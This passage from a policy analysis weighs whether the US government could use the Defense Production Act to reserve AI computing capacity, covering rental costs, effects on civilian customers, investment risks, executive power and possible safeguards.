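| Chip and price measure | Price per hour | Value of 21.6 million hours |
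| --- | --- | --- |
| H100, transactions, mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | $59 million |
| H100, median advertised price, mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | $76 million |
| B200, implied price, 28 November 2026 | $9.52 | $206 million |
| B300, implied price, 28 November 2026 | $10.85 | $234 million |

If the cluster uses H100s, the Pentagon could rent the same capacity for about $59 million at the October transaction price. Its budget request for Defense Production Act activities in fiscal 2027 is about 500 times as large. Saving money is therefore a poor reason for the order, which makes sense only if the Pentagon cannot find the chips in time.

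The effect on civilian customers depends on how many share the cluster. If one developer has rented all of it for a 90-day training run, the run is 90% complete when the reservation ends and needs nine more days on the full cluster, assuming the developer can shrink the run without other trouble. That delay is annoying but bearable. If the operator instead serves thousands of smaller customers, it chooses which ones to move, and start-ups and universities without long contracts would probably lose their places first.

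Defence agencies pay the operator only for the hours they order. If they use 40% of the reservation, they pay about $24 million. The other 13 million hours, worth about $36 million, go unused, and the operator receives nothing for them. Displaced customers bear their own losses. However, Baker doubts that section 707 covers tort claims, so a customer that suffered physical harm or damage might still try to sue the operator for negligence.

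Cloud companies already sell interruptible computing, which the provider can take back, and this could reduce the waste. On 1 December 2026 S&P Global's Platts division began publishing separate prices for interruptible and on-demand computing. An allocation order could let the operator rent out the reserved chips on interruptible terms until a rated order arrived. If those hours sold for half the normal price, the operator would recover about $18 million of the $36 million, and the government could pay the rest as a standby fee.

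The Pentagon could also agree such a fee in advance, by paying several cloud companies for the right to use 10,000 chips at short notice. This would achieve most of what the set-aside does without forcing companies to take part. It would fail only if too few companies were willing to sell the right, or if the emergency came before the Pentagon had bought it.

The US government already compels electricity companies to keep capacity on standby. Over 15 months, the Energy Department issued more than two dozen emergency orders to keep power plants from retiring. Each order lasts 90 days and costs the utilities millions of dollars, according to Rives (2026), in *Costs soaring for coal, gas plants under DOE emergency orders*. A time limit on a compute reservation would do little to reassure customers if officials could issue another order when the first expired.

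### Whether the wartime method would fit

The Controlled Materials Plan relied on standard units, a manageable number of suppliers, a bill of materials for each product and a claimant agency for each programme. Computing capacity only partly meets these conditions.

Computing capacity is less uniform than steel plate, which was much the same from any mill. An hour on an Nvidia B300 costs about four times as much as an hour on an H100. *The GPU compute index race begins* (Wong and Graham, 2026) describes how exchanges and new benchmark providers are trying to turn compute into something investors can trade. Platts publishes 16 daily prices for just four Nvidia chips.

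Officials could measure capacity in arithmetic operations instead, but that would ignore memory and the connections between chips, which help determine whether 10,000 chips can train one large model. It would be simpler to set separate amounts for each type of chip, as wartime officials did for carbon and alloy steel. Allocation therefore doesn't require a single unit, though having one would make it easier.

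The number of suppliers is harder to judge. New AI chips come mostly from Nvidia and TSMC, so officials could watch those two companies at least as easily as they once watched steel mills. But factories used up steel, so officials who controlled each quarter's output controlled most of the available supply. Chips last for years, and most of the compute available on any day is already in data centres, so officials would also have to deal with the chips' owners. The October sample of advertised H100 prices covered 34 providers, although Dodge describes the cloud market as concentrated in a few firms. An order to the largest operators would probably reach much of the capacity and could exempt the small ones.

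The weakest point in the case for allocating computing capacity is that requirements are hard to estimate. A wartime shipyard could work out how many tons of steel a cargo ship needed, but nobody can say with similar confidence how many chip-hours it will take to find the flaws in a weapon's software. Any estimate would also go out of date quickly, because newer models can do the same work with less computing.

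Buyers would also have good reason to exaggerate their needs. According to Sofi, federal regulators have warned that data-centre developers may ask several utilities to supply the same project, so planners can count it more than once. Forecasts of this kind already cost money. PJM's independent market monitor estimated that one auction, which raised $16.4 billion, would have raised about $6.5 billion less without data-centre demand. Forecast demand, rather than data centres already running, accounted for about $6.2 billion of that difference. If a committee of officials gave compute away for free, agencies would have even less reason to keep their requests modest.

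The Defense and Energy Departments could act as claimants for their own programmes, but universities, hospitals and start-ups have no obvious representative.

Government departments could also work against each other. In October 2026 an American emergency order allowed a power distributor to move large users to back-up supplies if necessary to prevent blackouts. These users could include data centres, according to Combs (2026) in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*. One department might therefore cut a data centre's grid power while another was reserving the centre's chips for defence.

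Dividing all the country's compute every quarter would raise all of these problems, but a fixed reservation at each large cluster would avoid many of them because officials would not have to rank every civilian use.

### Effects on investment

Companies may build less if they expect officials to divert their capacity. Lenders are already nervous about the chip-rental company CoreWeave. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that most of CoreWeave's debt carries 7% interest because its signed customers have good credit ratings, but buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15% to 16%. An order that interrupted customers' contracts could weaken the security behind the cheaper loans. If fear of such orders added one percentage point to the cost of borrowing $10 billion, a company would pay $100 million more a year, well above the $59 million that the reserved H100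 hours are worth.

Full payment, including for idle hours, would answer most of this objection, since the Defense Department is a safer customer than many AI companies. Experience from the Korean War is also somewhat reassuring. American aluminium output rose from 720,000 tons a year in 1950 to 1.5 million in 1954, according to Schadlow in the Hudson Institute's history of the Act, although officials allocated aluminium for two of those years. But the government was also using the Act to expand industry at the time, so the increase is evidence for combining allocation with support for new capacity, not for allocation alone.

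Some companies might build data centres abroad to avoid American orders. If the government reserved capacity only occasionally and paid full price, its orders would be unlikely to decide where a company builds, because power, permits and local opposition matter more. New York, for example, imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centres in the summer of 2026. Repeated orders without payment would give companies a stronger reason to leave. If an order displaced foreign customers, their governments might also retaliate, as China did after the Dutch order to Nexperia.

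Chips also become obsolete quickly, and nobody can store an unused chip-hour. An operator that loses a quarter's revenue from its newest chips may never earn it back. But older chips lose value more slowly than this objection implies. An H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, would still bring in about $24,000 if rented constantly for a year at October's transaction price. Officials could limit the harm by reserving older chips whenever they were good enough for the job.

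### Favouritism, threats and executive power

Officials who allocate computing capacity would help decide which companies can train new models, so companies would have a strong reason to lobby them. Grabow's complaint about favoured industries would then apply to allocation as well as subsidies. Commerce could take the same percentage of capacity from every operator above a published size, in line with its existing fairness rule. That would determine who gives up capacity but not who receives it, so officials would also need to publish the recipients and the reasons for choosing them, except where secrecy was essential.

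A formula would also make it harder to use an order against a disfavoured company. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that officials may turn to the Act to pressure a single firm. A developer that rents its chips would be especially exposed, because an order to its cloud provider could cut its supply without naming the developer. Rozenshtein argues in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that Congress should set the rules for military AI, not the Pentagon or Anthropic. The same argument applies to compute, since a company can plan around a published rule much more easily than around a minister's or secretary's displeasure.

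The concentration of power in the executive is the hardest problem to solve. The government could use the same chips for missile defence one week and mass surveillance the next, perhaps without the data centre's operator knowing, whereas steel cut for a ship is of little use for anything else. A president who could also deny compute to others would have power over many companies, universities and news organisations that depend on it.

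Supporters of allocation can reply that the President already holds similar powers over steel and transport, and that courts and Congress can stop abuses. But courts usually defer to the President on defence needs, and Congress would have to overcome a veto to end the power early. These limits on oversight are a good reason to restrict any reservation to a stated military task and a short period, even if a broader order would be lawful.

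### Safeguards

Besides the sunset clause and the courts, Baker cites another protection, which is that the Act does not require companies to accept contracts below fair market value. He warns that fair value is hard to establish in an emergency. The new price indices would help establish it for compute, although officials would need to use pre-crisis prices or accept prices that the crisis had raised.

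He also wants Congress to require more detailed and timely reports on emergency use, including the contracts and incentives involved. H.R. 7688 would require agencies to report on their strategies for using the Act and to consult the Defense Production Act Committee, an existing group of agencies, on a consistent system of priorities and allocations.

The bill's emergency condition and time limit would probably not cover an order reserving rented chip-hours, because the order would be for a service. Congress could extend them to such orders by adding services to section 101(b). It could also require the government to pay for capacity it reserves but does not use.

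Under IFP's proposal, companies in its Special Compute Zones would get help with power and permits in return for protecting their models and data centres against foreign governments' hackers. Because the companies want this help, the government could get better security without a compulsory order.

Much of this work has to happen before an emergency. Baker recommends finding out now which companies and institutions would resist an allocation of computing capacity, and why. He thinks many of their concerns would ease if they knew what the government was considering. Officials could start by telling large cloud companies what share of their capacity the government might reserve, for how long and at what price, and asking which customers' service would be unsafe to interrupt.
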